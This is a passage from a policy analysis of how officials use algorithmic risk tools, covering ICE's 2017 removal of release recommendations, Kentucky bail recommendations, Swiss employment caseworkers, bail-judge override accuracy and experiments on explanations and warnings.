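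Judges in criminal bail cases behave differently from ICE officers. In one setting that Hausman cites, judges overrode 12% of release recommendations and more than half of detention recommendations. ICE officers virtually never overrode a recommendation to detain. Hausman knows of no court where judges did the same, and suggests that the officers did so because they lack a judge's independence.

### What else changed in 2017

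In January 2017 President Trump signed an executive order on immigration enforcement, and in February the Homeland Security Secretary, John Kelly, told officers to treat all immigration violations alike. ICE then arrested many more people whom the tool rated as low risk. Hausman's design handles these changes reasonably well because they began months before June 5, so their effects should appear in the trend before that date. If officers had kept judging cases as before, the new arrests should also have raised the release rate.

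The New York data are more troubling for the design. Koulish and Evans found that supervisors' override rate for people rated a low risk to public safety rose from about 15% in February 2017 to almost 40% in May, before ICE changed the tool. They interpret this as a sign that staff rejected release first and ICE then wrote that practice into the software. The override rate dropped quickly in June, which was inevitable because there were no release recommendations left to override.

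New York is only one of the offices covered by Hausman's national estimate. But if releases were falling steeply everywhere that spring, the size of the estimated jump depends on how closely the fitted trend follows that decline. If the trend line were too flat, the estimate of the software's effect would include some of the earlier decline.

A more serious difficulty is that ICE changed several things at once. The revised tool also referred cases to supervisors two-thirds less often, and its flight-risk scores changed. Hausman says the data cannot separate the effect of the new scores from that of the new recommendations. The ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy* reports that plaintiffs in a later lawsuit say the tool was altered to assume a high risk for many people, however long they had lived in the country. ICE had announced its 2014 and 2015 revisions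 to field office directors by email. If it did the same in 2017, the estimate includes the effect of that email.

Hausman's result is therefore good evidence that ICE cut releases by issuing a new version of its software, but weaker evidence that removing the release recommendation alone had this effect.

### Why half of the releases survived

The new version no longer recommended release, but officers and supervisors kept the same legal power to release people. They could still do so if the tool referred a case to a supervisor or if they overrode a recommendation to detain.

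Some invented numbers that fit Hausman's findings show how this could work. Suppose that before the change, the tool referred 24 of every 100 cases to supervisors, who released a quarter of them, or 6 people. Officers and supervisors released another 4 people by following the tool's recommendation to release, for a total of 10. After the change, the tool referred only 8 cases, of which supervisors again released a quarter, or 2 people, and it recommended detention in the other 92. If staff overrode 3 of those 92 recommendations, the total fell to 5.

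In this example, the loss of the release recommendation removes 4 releases, the drop in referrals removes another 4, and the extra overrides restore 3. The real proportions may be different. But releases might also fall at an agency that kept its release recommendation and only referred fewer doubtful cases to a supervisor.

### Information, instruction or cost

Officers may have taken a release recommendation as evidence that someone was safe to let go, and erred on the side of detention without it. But the supervisor's screen had always shown the two risk levels separately, so most of that information was still available. And once nearly everyone received a recommendation to detain, it carried little information about anyone. Officers who were using it to learn about the case should have begun to discount it, but they hardly did. This explanation is more plausible if officers did not realise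 that the tool had changed, though it would have been hard to miss for long that it never recommended release.

Alternatively, officers may have read the change as an instruction from headquarters. This fits the timing, since the president had just called for an end to "catch and release". It also fits the New York overrides, which rose while the tool was still recommending release, so staff there seem to have learned of the new policy from somewhere other than the software.

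A third possibility is that the change made release harder and riskier for officers. Before June 2017, officers could follow a release recommendation without explanation but had to give reasons if they wanted to detain the person instead. Afterwards, officers who wanted to release someone against a recommendation to detain had to give reasons and ran a greater risk that a supervisor would reverse the decision. Having to give reasons cannot have been much of a deterrent by itself, because officers had rejected most release recommendations despite the same requirement. Being overruled, or being blamed for what a released person did later, would matter more, and both make release riskier for the officer than detention.

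Instructions from above and the difficulty of overriding the tool explain the findings better than the information in its recommendations does. Hausman's results cannot separate the first two explanations, which probably reinforced each other. Cases that the tool referred to a supervisor without a recommendation might help, because the supervisor could release someone without justifying an override. If releases also fell among comparable referred cases, that would point to an instruction from above. Another test would compare officers whose supervisors often reversed releases with officers whose supervisors seldom did. If the difficulty of overriding the tool drove the decline, releases should have fallen further in the first group.

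Hausman's study concerns agency officials doing their ordinary work, so it applies to benefits and licensing offices more directly than the bail trials do, especially where examiners answer to a supervisor. However, ICE's change pushed officers in the direction they already leaned, as Koulish and Calvo's figures show, and a change at another agency may not. A benefits agency that stopped its tool from recommending denial might meet much more resistance from examiners used to denying claims.

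### The New York lawsuit

In 2020 the New York Civil Liberties Union and The Bronx Defenders, a public defence organisation, sued ICE over detention decisions in its New York field office. Hausman analysed the data for the plaintiffs. The Intercept reported that the office had departed from the tool's recommendation less than 1% of the time since 2017, and that detainees received only a basic form saying ICE had decided to detain them. According to the lawsuit, immigration judges granted bond to about 40% of the people ICE had detained once they finally heard their cases. Judges may have had more evidence than the officers, but the figure suggests that the office was holding many people whom an independent adjudicator would have released.

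The plaintiffs described a "No-Release Policy" that began in mid-2017. ICE denied ever having one, according to Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022). Koulish and Evans's yearly figures complicate the plaintiffs' account, because most of the fall in releases came in 2015, two years before the tool lost its release recommendation. The court later used averages for 2013 to mid-2017, which don't show this earlier fall. The 2017 change is clearer among people with low scores for both danger and flight risk. The office still released 30–40% of them after the 2015 revision, but fewer than 5% under the 2017 version.

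In 2020 a federal judge ordered the office to stop detaining nearly everyone and to assess each person individually. The parties settled in March 2022. According to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, the settlement requires ICE to consider release in every covered case, record its assessment, train its officers and report regularly to the plaintiffs' lawyers. These terms regulate what officers do but do not change the recommendations the tool can make.

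They had little effect. Between March 2022 and February 2025, the office released 0.8% of people and set a bond for 0.4%, according to Newsday. Judge Alvin Hellerstein ruled in 2025 that the office had not changed its practices "in any measurable way". He ordered ICE to work out a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers and extended the monitoring by a day for each day of non-compliance. President Biden was in office for almost all of that period, so the practice had continued after the administration that removed the release recommendation left office.

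### Detention decisions in 2026

It is unclear whether ICE officers still use the Risk Classification Assessment. ICE now says that officers have no discretion for a tool to inform in the cases of many people they arrest. In a July 2025 memo, ICE told staff that people who entered the country without admission may not have a bond hearing and must stay in custody during their deportation cases unless they are released through a separate power called parole. Family ties and a clean record, which once lowered a person's scores, do not exempt anyone from this rule.

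More than 300 judges had rejected this policy by February 2026, according to a letter published by the Office of Rep. Jayapal (2026). That month, a federal judge set aside the immigration board decision that immigration judges had relied on to refuse bond hearings (Dawn, *Trump admin expands ICE authority to detain refugees*, 2026). On April 9, 2026, ICE was holding 66,978 people, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), more than its average for any fiscal year from 1996 to 2025.

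## Why do adjudicators follow or depart from a recommendation, and are the departures better?

An algorithmic output can change a decision by changing what the adjudicator believes about the case, or by making it more burdensome for her to decide differently. Suppose a claims examiner thinks a claim is good and then sees "deny" on her screen. She may reread the file and find a weakness she had missed. Or she may still think the claim is good but hesitate to grant it, because she would have to write a justification and answer for it if a reviewer disagreed. The effort, scrutiny or blame that an adjudicator personally faces for an override is the deviation cost.

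Why officials follow a tool affects how an agency can fix it. If they follow it because they believe it, its influence should grow with its accuracy, and the agency can correct misplaced trust by telling them how often the tool errs. If they follow it because overriding it is burdensome, a poor tool can have as much influence as a good one. Hausman could not tell these reasons apart in the ICE data, but evidence from a change in Kentucky's courts comes closer to separating them.

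### Kentucky's bail judges

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. After an arrest, a court officer added up points for a checklist of risk factors, mostly about criminal history. A total of 0–5 meant low risk, 6–13 moderate and 14–24 high. The officer then phoned a judge to describe the case and could choose to mention the risk level. The judge decided within minutes.

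On June 8, 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Because the law did not change how risk was scored, it gave judges recommendations but little new information.

In Albright's model, a judge who demands money bail may end up jailing someone who cannot pay, and a judge who does not demand it may take the blame if the defendant disappears or is arrested again. The judge demands money when

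probability of misconduct × cost of misconduct > probability of detention × cost of detention.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of misconduct is 20% and the judge weighs the blame for it at 10 units, so the expected blame from release is 2 units. Suppose also that half of the defendants who must pay for release stay in jail, and that the judge weighs each such detention at 3 units, so the expected burden of demanding money is 1.5 units. The judge therefore demands money. If a recommendation to release lowers the blame from 10 units to 7, the expected blame falls to 1.4 units and the judge releases the defendant without payment, even though the judge's belief about the risk hasn't changed. A recommendation that only conveyed the risk level would change nothing for a judge who already knew it.

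After Kentucky's law took effect, judges' use of release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points in low- and moderate-risk cases relative to high-risk cases, from a base of 31%. Albright also compared defendants whose scores fell just on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. Before the law, those just below the line were already 6.5 points more likely to avoid money bail, partly because the judge heard "moderate" instead of "high". Afterwards the gap was 12.7 points. The 6.2-point increase, on a base of 16%, is the estimated effect of the recommendation.

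The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. To separate this change from the effect of the recommendation, Albright looks at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The label made a difference of 7.9 points there before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already been using it in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% lowers the estimated effect of the recommendation to 4.6 points at the lowest. The recommendation therefore raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points for people charged with a misdemeanour who had no risk factors, whom judges could easily have recognised as low risk without a tool.

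This is strong evidence that the recommendation did more than inform judges. The evidence that it changed their decisions by shielding them from blame is weaker, because Albright infers the change in blame from the change in decisions. The recommendation also came from the state legislature, so judges may have followed it out of respect for a statute, or because they took it as a sign of how much risk the public would accept. An agency whose leadership sets a tool's threshold is in much the same position as that legislature. An agency that buys advisory software and says nothing about the threshold should probably expect a smaller effect.

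Judges could also override the recommendation by saying a few words such as "flight risk" on the phone, and they departed from it in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended release without money bail. Albright's data stop two years after the change, so they may miss much of the later fading that Stevenson found.

### Whom the public blames

A recommendation gives an official cover only if other people are willing to blame the tool instead. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested this in two survey experiments on Americans, with samples collected from 2021 to 2022. Participants read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. Depending on the version, the judge decided alone, agreed with an algorithm that recommended probation, or disagreed with one that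 recommended prison. In the first experiment, some participants read versions in which an experienced probation officer advised the judge, either alone or together with the algorithm.

The first experiment, with about 2,800 people, found that following the algorithm did not shield the judge from blame. Participants blamed the judge slightly more for following the algorithm (by 9% of the scale) or overriding it (by 6%) than for deciding alone, and the difference between the two increases could be due to chance. They also blamed the algorithm when it had been wrong, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result. Advice from the probation officer had a similar effect. In the second experiment, with 1,423 people, neither following nor overriding the algorithm significantly changed how much participants blamed the judge.

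Participants disagreed in ways the averages don't show. When the judge overrode the algorithm, participants with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about a third more than those with the least. Others, including one who commented "They hold the office", seem to have felt that a judge who followed the algorithm had delegated the job to it.

Albright's explanation could be right despite this result, because judges act on the blame they expect, and their expectations may be wrong. Participants also read that computer scientists and criminal justice experts had designed the algorithm, which is weaker protection than a statute. Public opinion matters little to a claims examiner, since few members of the public will ever learn the examiner's name. The people who might blame an examiner are supervisors, quality reviewers and auditors, and the experiments did not test how they assign blame.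 An agency could test this by giving its reviewers the same faulty decisions, some with a matching recommendation attached and some without.

### How a prediction can remove cover

A tool that makes no recommendation can also change how much effort a case takes. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) analyses a trial run in 2013 and 2014 by the employment service of the Swiss canton of Fribourg. The service tested a statistical model that predicted how many days each newly registered job seeker would be out of work. The model is old technology, but the participants were agency staff handling their ordinary caseload, which makes the trial more relevant here than most research on judges.

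Swiss caseworkers schedule meetings with job seekers, set how many applications they must send, assign them to programmes and can sanction those who do not comply. At the first meeting, the caseworker recorded impressions such as the person's motivation and forecast how long the person would be unemployed. The model combined these impressions with administrative data. In a randomly selected half of the cases, the caseworker then saw the model's prediction on a coloured "barometer". The sample covers 3,183 job seekers and 86 caseworkers, and each caseworker had some cases with the barometer and some without.

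The canton wanted caseworkers to spot people heading for long-term unemployment and help them early. Caseworkers instead gave more of their time to people with good prospects. The table shows the effect of displaying the prediction, in percentage points, calculated from the published estimates.

| Predicted time out of work | Second meeting within 30 days | Left unemployment for a job within 3 months | Left unemployment for a job within 12 months |
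|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days or less | +5.9 | +6.6 | +5.0 |
| 91–180 days | −1.1 | −0.8 | +2.7 |
| More than 180 days | −1.5 | −0.7 | −0.8 |

Short and medium predictions differ significantly in their effects on meetings and on finding a job within three months, but not on finding one within twelve months. The extra meetings may therefore only have brought forward jobs that people would have found anyway. Earnings over the next two years and the share of people who became unemployed again did not change.

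Showing the prediction left sanctions and programme places, the outcomes in the trial closest to administrative adjudication, largely unchanged. The finding that applies to other agencies is therefore about attention. This can still matter to a claimant, because an examiner who spends longer on a file is more likely to find the missing record.

The predictions changed who got an early appointment, but changed beliefs do not explain the extra meetings. Official guidelines suggested seeing the most employable people at least once every two months and most others once or twice a month, so a caseworker who believed a prediction of short unemployment should have scheduled fewer meetings. About three months later, caseworkers had revised their own forecasts only slightly more when they had seen a prediction. They had little reason to trust the predictions, which explained less than 1% of the variation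 in how long people were actually unemployed, compared with 3.3% for the caseworkers' forecasts.

In the half of cases where no prediction was displayed, caseworkers did not favour the people they themselves expected to find work quickly. This is evidence against cream-skimming, which means concentrating on easy cases because they produce good statistics, since caseworkers who cream-skim would do so even without a prediction.

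Arni and Körtner explain the result by what a supervisor can infer from a bad outcome. Swiss employment offices have a performance index that gives half its weight to getting people back to work quickly, and many supervisors discuss performance with individual caseworkers. Without a prediction, a caseworker whose client is still unemployed after five months can say that it was a hard case. If the file contains a prediction of 80 days, the supervisor can compare the outcome with it and ask what went wrong. A prediction of 300 days would give the supervisor no reason to ask.

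In the simpler version of their model, the supervisor allows a case to last κ*p* days, where *p* is the prediction and κ is the leeway. The caseworker expects the case to last *b* days without extra effort, and effort *e* shortens that to *b*(1 − *e*). The least effort that avoids blame is then

*e* = 1 − κ*p*/*b*.

With κ = 1, a caseworker who expects 100 days and sees a prediction of 80 has to shorten the case by 20% to meet the benchmark. A prediction of 120 days requires no extra effort. But a caseworker who expects 400 days would have to shorten the case by 80% to meet an 80-day benchmark, and has little reason to try if that seems hopeless. A second version of the model captures this by assuming that effort improves the odds of meeting the benchmark but doesn't guarantee it. The model therefore implies that extra effort goes mainly to people for whom the computer and the caseworker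 both expect a short spell.

The data only partly fit this model. When both forecasts were 90 days or less, showing the prediction raised the chance of an early second meeting by about 13 percentage points. A short prediction had no effect when the caseworker expected 91–180 days, and it added about 6 points when the caseworker expected more than 180. The model implies a larger effect in the 91–180 group than in the over-180 group, but both groups are small and the estimates are noisy.

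A bigger gap in the argument is that the model assumes supervisors looked at the predictions when they judged results, but the trial did not record whether they did. Caseworkers might also have thought that someone with a good score needed only a small push. A new trial could test the benchmark explanation by showing predictions only to caseworkers in some offices and to both caseworkers and supervisors in others.

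If Arni and Körtner are right, recommendations and predictions can affect accountability in opposite ways. An official who follows a recommendation can later cite it to defend the decision, whereas a prediction specifies no action to cite and sets a target the official may miss. Where supervisors track results, staff may therefore find a prediction harder to work with than a recommendation, even though agencies sometimes prefer predictions because they seem to leave officials freer.

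### What it takes to reject a recommendation

Adjudicators may be discouraged from departing from a recommendation partly by the extra effort it takes. Fribourg's caseworkers found the trial's questionnaire so cumbersome that they largely refused to fill it in until supervisors made it almost compulsory. Staff who resist one extra form will probably also be reluctant to override a recommendation if doing so requires another.

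Some systems, including ICE's, have asked for a reason only when the official rejects the recommendation. If accepting takes one click and rejecting takes five minutes of writing, an official who handles 40 cases a day and doubts a quarter of the recommendations would spend 50 minutes a day acting on every doubt. Under a production quota, she will save her overrides for the cases she feels surest about. The rule may do some good, because a doubt she cannot explain may be a weak one. But it will also suppress some correct overrides, and the agreement rate will rise whether the lost overrides were good or bad. Reviewers also get explanations only for overrides. An agency could reduce this imbalance by asking for reasons in a random sample of acceptances too.

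How hard it is to justify an override depends on who reads the reason. ICE's lopsided overrides suggest that requiring reasons will tend to discourage the overrides that managers dislike and do little to stop the ones they welcome.

The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool applies business rules to immigration records, recommends a possible next action on a case and lists the results in order of priority. ICO's *Home Office* (2024), a freedom-of-information decision by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, records the department's account of the tool. The department said that staff can accept or reject each recommendation, that "there are no targets on levels of accept and rejects", and that IPIC "provides recommendations only".

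Having no targets removes one pressure on staff, but others could remain if rejecting a recommendation takes much longer than accepting it or if managers can see who rejects most often. The priority order also limits departures, because an official can reject the recommendation on the screen but cannot override the tool's treatment of a record so far down the list that nobody opens it.

Outsiders have had trouble checking any of this. The ICO ruled that the Home Office could withhold some information about the rules, under an exemption that protects the operation of immigration controls. In August 2025 the campaign group Privacy International complained to the ICO about the department's recommendation tools. With its *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025), the group published redacted copies of an impact assessment and of separate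 IPIC manuals for managers and caseworkers. Logs of how long staff spend on each acceptance and rejection would be better evidence of their freedom in practice than their formal right to reject.

### Do overrides make decisions more accurate?

Making overrides easier is only worthwhile if officials override well. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines this for 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, using 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The judges received a report with two risk scores, a recommendation and details the tool did not use, such as the full charges or signs of mental illness. Like the Utah judges, they generally decided from the paperwork, much as claims examiners do, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes.

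The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations. An ideal test of whether they were right would compare the people they released with the people the tool would have released. But nobody can observe whether the defendants a judge detained would have missed a court date or committed a new offence if released. A judge can also look accurate by releasing very few people. Angelova and colleagues address both problems in steps.

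1. They take a judge's release rate, say 80%, and find the score cut-off at which the tool would also release 80% of defendants. An override that only reflects a stricter or more lenient attitude then does not count as a mistake.
2. They estimate how many of the people below that cut-off would commit misconduct if judges released all of them. Cases reach judges more or less at random within a given time and shift, so each judge sees a similar mix of people. Suppose that judges who release 80% of this group see misconduct in 12% of those released, and judges who release 90% see it in 13%. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% gives 14%.
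3. They compare that figure with the judge's own record. If 17% of the people this judge released committed misconduct, the judge did 3 points worse than the tool would have done while releasing the same number of people.
4. They repeat this for every judge and adjust for chance, because some judges decided few cases.

Without the random assignment, one could only assume the best or the worst about every detained defendant, and the share of judges who do worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

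An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and 10% did better. On average, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of judges could have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override. The abstract of Angelova and colleagues' paper in the *Review of Economic Studies* gives the same 90% and 10% figures.

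The 90% is a share of judges, not overrides, so a judge with many good overrides and slightly more bad ones would still be counted in it. The result also depends on extrapolating correctly to a release rate nobody has observed, although other methods of extrapolation gave similar estimates. The outcome measure includes arrests, which reflect where the police look as well as what people do.

The better and worse judges overrode the tool about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, but they differed in how they used facts that the tool left out. The worse judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk people after a different defendant on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, though that arrest was no evidence about the person in front of them. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to mental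 health, substance abuse and money, while the worse judges attached more to demographic factors such as race. The better judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but the two groups had similar years of experience.

An agency would struggle to reserve overrides for the 10% of judges who make them well, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify that group reliably, even with several hundred cases per judge on average. It could more easily act on the reasons for overrides. It might tell staff which facts outside the tool have proved useful and which have proved misleading.

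The city also required the staff who prepared the judges' reports to justify overrides. They could recommend a departure from the tool only in specified situations and with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. The approval requirement may not have caused that imbalance, but it clearly did not produce an even-handed check on the tool's errors.

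### Child welfare and legal entitlements

Child-welfare agencies also use algorithms to assess risks such as child abuse, but they have a much less settled idea of what a correct decision is. For *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues spent eight months in a Midwestern agency that served about 900 families. They attended 55 meetings, interviewed 20 people and studied four algorithms in daily use, which covered matters such as the stability of foster placements and the risk of sex trafficking. They argue that public agencies poorly and inconsistently define the outcomes they predict. A family's situation may also stabilise and deteriorate several times, so whether a decision looks correct depends on when someone checks.

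As with bail, agencies that screen reports of child abuse often cannot observe the outcomes they would need to judge a decision. If a screener closes a report without a visit to the family, later harm may never come to light. If the agency removes the child, nobody learns what would have happened at home. An investigation can also turn up problems that would have gone unrecorded without it, which makes the tool's warning look right. Arni and Körtner cite a randomised trial by Grimon and Mills (2022) as evidence that algorithmic information improves outcomes in child protection. That is encouraging about the tools, but it does not show whether the cases in which staff overrode them went well. Saxena and colleagues add that tools built around risk leave out the quality of a child's life and the services an agency can offer. A caseworker who overrides a score for one of those reasons may be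 pursuing a different and legitimate aim.

Bail is unusual because the law in that city let judges consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues point out that sentencing judges may pursue several aims at once, which makes it hard to measure whether their overrides are accurate. The same difficulty arises when an immigration officer may lawfully weigh family ties and health as well as flight risk.

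It is even harder to judge whether a decision on a benefit claim was correct. The claimant is entitled to the benefit if the evidence meets a legal test, and no later event reveals whether it did. A court can see whether a released defendant returns, but nothing a veteran does after a denial can prove that the VA owed him the money. Agencies therefore rely on substitutes, such as the results of appeals. But claimants rarely appeal when they are granted benefits, so appeals seldom reveal wrongful grants, and an appeal may be decided on evidence that the first examiner never had. Cordle's eventual success before the Board does not by itself show that the earlier raters misjudged the files they had.

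Past decisions are a worse substitute, because a tool trained on them predicts what the agency would usually have done. If the agency has been misreading the law for years, every rater who reads it correctly will appear to have overridden the tool wrongly.

A better test would have experienced adjudicators decide a random sample of granted and denied claims again, without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. At least two should decide each claim, so that the agency learns how often they disagree. They should nearly always agree when a rule fixes the result, as with the VA's presumptive conditions, and the agency could then say with some confidence which overrides were wrong. But when a claim depends on how to weigh conflicting medical opinions, the agency might be able to say only that an override was unusual.

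## Do explanations push adjudicators towards the rule or towards their own judgement?

Agencies that worry about officials wrongly overriding a tool, or agreeing with it without thinking, often propose explaining the tool's output to them. These explanations are legally separate from the reasons an agency owes the claimant. Regulators have recommended them for high-stakes systems on the theory that officials who can see why a tool recommends "deny" will know when to disagree. But an explanation could also make officials more willing to follow the tool.

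### Five things an examiner might see

Suppose a veteran claims compensation for a damaged knee, and an algorithmic tool recommends denying the claim. The tool failed to read page 87 of her file, a ship medic's handwritten note saying that she hurt the knee falling from a ladder. The examiner might see any of the following explanations next to the recommendation.

| Type of explanation | What the examiner reads |
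|---|---|
| Factors behind the output | "No knee treatment in service records. First diagnosis eleven years after discharge." |
| Counterfactual: a change in the facts that would change the output | "With knee treatment in service, the recommendation would be 'grant'." |
| Statement of uncertainty | "Reviewers upheld 7 in 10 denials with this score." |
| Warning about the tool's limits | "This tool often misreads handwriting." |
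| Links to evidence | Links to the discharge examination and the first diagnosis |

The factors include a false statement that she can check against the file. The counterfactual shows that one missing record would decide the claim, so the record is worth searching for. The statement of uncertainty shows that the denial may well be wrong, but not where to look. The warning gives her a reason to check handwritten pages in this file and every other file. The links save her time, but they lead to the pages the tool used, which don't include page 87.

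### Exposing errors or supplying reasons

One hypothesis is that explanations expose errors and so free examiners to use their own judgement. An examiner who has seen the medic's note and then reads "no knee treatment in service records" knows that the recommendation rests on a mistake. The opposite hypothesis is that explanations give examiners ready-made reasons to follow the tool. An examiner who is unsure, and has many other claims to decide that day, can put the tool's plausible explanation in the decision letter, whereas to grant the claim she would have to write her own. This makes following the tool easier relative to overriding it, so its cut-offs work more like a rule.

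If explanations expose errors, people should reject bad advice more often when it is explained, but if explanations supply reasons to agree, people should accept it more often. Under either hypothesis, people may follow good advice more often when it is explained, so an experiment can distinguish between the hypotheses only if the researchers know which recommendations were wrong.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a general experiment on AI advice, compared people's decisions with and without written explanations. Explanations raised "appropriate reliance", which means following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was laid out. This gain came from people accepting correct advice more often. Explanations did not measurably help them catch errors, as participants rejected incorrect advice 40.0% of the time without explanations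 and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants followed an AI prediction more often when it came with a neutral written explanation than when they saw it alone. The most persuasive explanations seemed to work less well, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. Drawing on earlier studies, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) attributes greater reliance on explained predictions to people's tendency to believe a plausible explanation without checking its accuracy or logic.

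Explanations can be more useful if they sometimes contradict the recommendation. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), an algorithm chose which written analysis of a case to show people who were predicting incomes or reoffending. It tended to pick analyses that supported the recommendation when it was right and contradicted it when it was wrong, and people relied on the advice more appropriately. A benefits agency could try the simpler approach of showing the strongest evidence for and against every claim.

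Links to evidence might help for the same reason, since a document can contradict the tool. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the evidence trusted the AI less, while people who used its explanations trusted it more. This is only a correlation, and people who already distrusted the AI may have been more likely to look at the evidence.

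### Eight judges and the defendant who might have been

*If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022) tested counterfactual explanations on eight sitting US state judges. The judges averaged 16 years on the bench, and all worked in districts that used the Public Safety Assessment, the tool from the Dane County and Utah bail trials. Each judge spent about an hour on a video call, thinking aloud while deciding four or five realistic but invented cases.

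The judge read the charge, the defendant's record and the tool's recommendation, and made a decision. The researchers then showed the judge single changes to the record, such as one more failure to appear in court, that would have made the recommendation stricter or more lenient. The judge could then revise the decision.

At first the judges took the changes to be real. One asked whether the defendant now had only one failure to appear, and several were baffled that the same man's record seemed to have become both better and worse. When the researchers explained that the changes were hypothetical, the judges ignored them. The researchers gave the last four judges a live presentation on how to use the counterfactuals. Nearly all of them could then explain what a counterfactual was, but they still made the same mistake. The counterfactuals changed none of the eight judges' decisions.

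The judges took the counterfactuals as descriptions of the person, though they were meant to describe the tool. Yacoby and colleagues attribute this to legal training, because lawyers learn to ask whether an injury would have happened if the defendant had acted differently, but they do not ask how the case would look if the defendant were someone else. An examiner who made the same mistake on the knee claim might grant or deny it based on a record that does not exist.

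The study had no comparison group, and the judges saw the counterfactuals only after they had made a decision, which may have made them reluctant to change it. The finding that people misread this format is better supported than the finding that it has no effect, because all eight judges misread it and training did not prevent that.

Counterfactuals may be more useful in benefit claims than in bail decisions, because claimants can still add documents to their files, whereas a defendant's past is fixed. If the examiner learns that one service record would change the recommendation, she can ask for it. One of the judges made a similar point, saying the counterfactuals might suggest what to ask the lawyers at a hearing.

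The judges' comments on the tool also bear on whether it was binding in practice. One tended to adopt its recommendation "for purposes of consistency" when it was close to the judge's own view. Another said that during training judges had "been asked to go with the PSA" so that evaluators could assess it, an instruction that explaining the score would not have removed. This judge sometimes followed the recommendation even when it seemed too demanding of the defendant.

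### Dutch police officers and advice that fits

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just like I thought*, gave 124 Dutch police officers descriptions of a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. For each crime, officers had to choose between two places to intercept the suspects, and a mock AI system recommended one of them. The researchers knew from interviews with police which place most officers would favour. They randomly varied whether the system recommended that place or the other, and whether it gave a reason. For the robbery, the reason given for the place most officers would favour was that robbers often flee by the highway.

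The officers completed 294 cases and rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7. When the recommendation went against police intuition, trust averaged 4.73 without an explanation and 4.98 with one. When it matched police intuition, trust averaged 5.26 without an explanation and 5.25 with one. Trust differed significantly depending on whether the recommendation matched police intuition, but adding an explanation had no significant effect.

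Selten and colleagues call their result a "sobering message" for people with high hopes of explainable AI, but their data are less decisive than that. The confidence interval for the explanation's effect runs from a small reduction in trust to a gain of 0.4 points, about as large as the estimated effect of fit. They also tested only whether explanations affected trust, not whether they affected the officer's choice of location. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it, but an explanation might also affect choices without changing trust.

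Selten and colleagues also conclude that officers follow advice that confirms what they already think. But without a comparison group that saw no recommendation, officers' agreement with the advice does not show that it influenced them. The researchers had such a group, but left it out of the analysis because they could not use it to test their hypotheses.

The mock explanations were also short rules of thumb about criminals, with no errors for an officer to find, so the study provides little evidence about whether an explanation can expose a mistake. It does suggest that one sentence of reasoning will not make an examiner with a firm view of a claim trust a contrary recommendation much more.

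### Warnings about the tool's limits

In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing on two conditions (EPIC, *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks*, 2016). The score may not be the only factor in the sentence, and judges must receive written warnings about the tool's shortcomings. Agencies can easily copy this approach because it requires no change to the software.

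Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested the warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience. They used fifty past cases in which they knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. According to a summary by Max Planck Law, a network of legal research institutes, the warnings changed people's estimates of the risk and their confidence in those estimates, but did not change their bail decisions or make them better at identifying the defendants who reoffended.

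Rewriting the warnings in plain language made essentially no difference, and neither did telling people that the predictions had low accuracy. Engel and Grgić-Hlača then added feedback on past answers, payment for correct answers and strong graphical warnings. With all of these together, people followed the advice less, but they mostly stopped following it in cases where it was closer to the truth.

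That last result is a problem for both hypotheses. The warnings made people rely less on the tool, as explanations should under the first hypothesis, but relying on it less made their decisions worse. People who read a general warning learn that the tool makes mistakes but not which of its outputs are mistaken, so they have to guess. A claims examiner might guess better than a juror because she knows more about her cases, but she might also stop noticing a warning that appears on every file.

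### Admissions readers and a score that could have been different

Two models that are about equally accurate overall may give the same person quite different scores, and a single score doesn't show this uncertainty. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) studied whether it affects the decisions of professional admissions officers doing their ordinary work at a selective American university.

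The researchers built two models that predicted admission from the same kinds of information, one trained on a single year of past applications and the other on two years. Each model gave every applicant a score from 1 to 10, and the two scores differed for 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each application, the software showed readers one of the two scores at random. The readers saw no statement of uncertainty and did not know which model had produced the score. The experiment therefore tests whether uncertainty in the scores affected decisions, but not whether disclosing that uncertainty would help.

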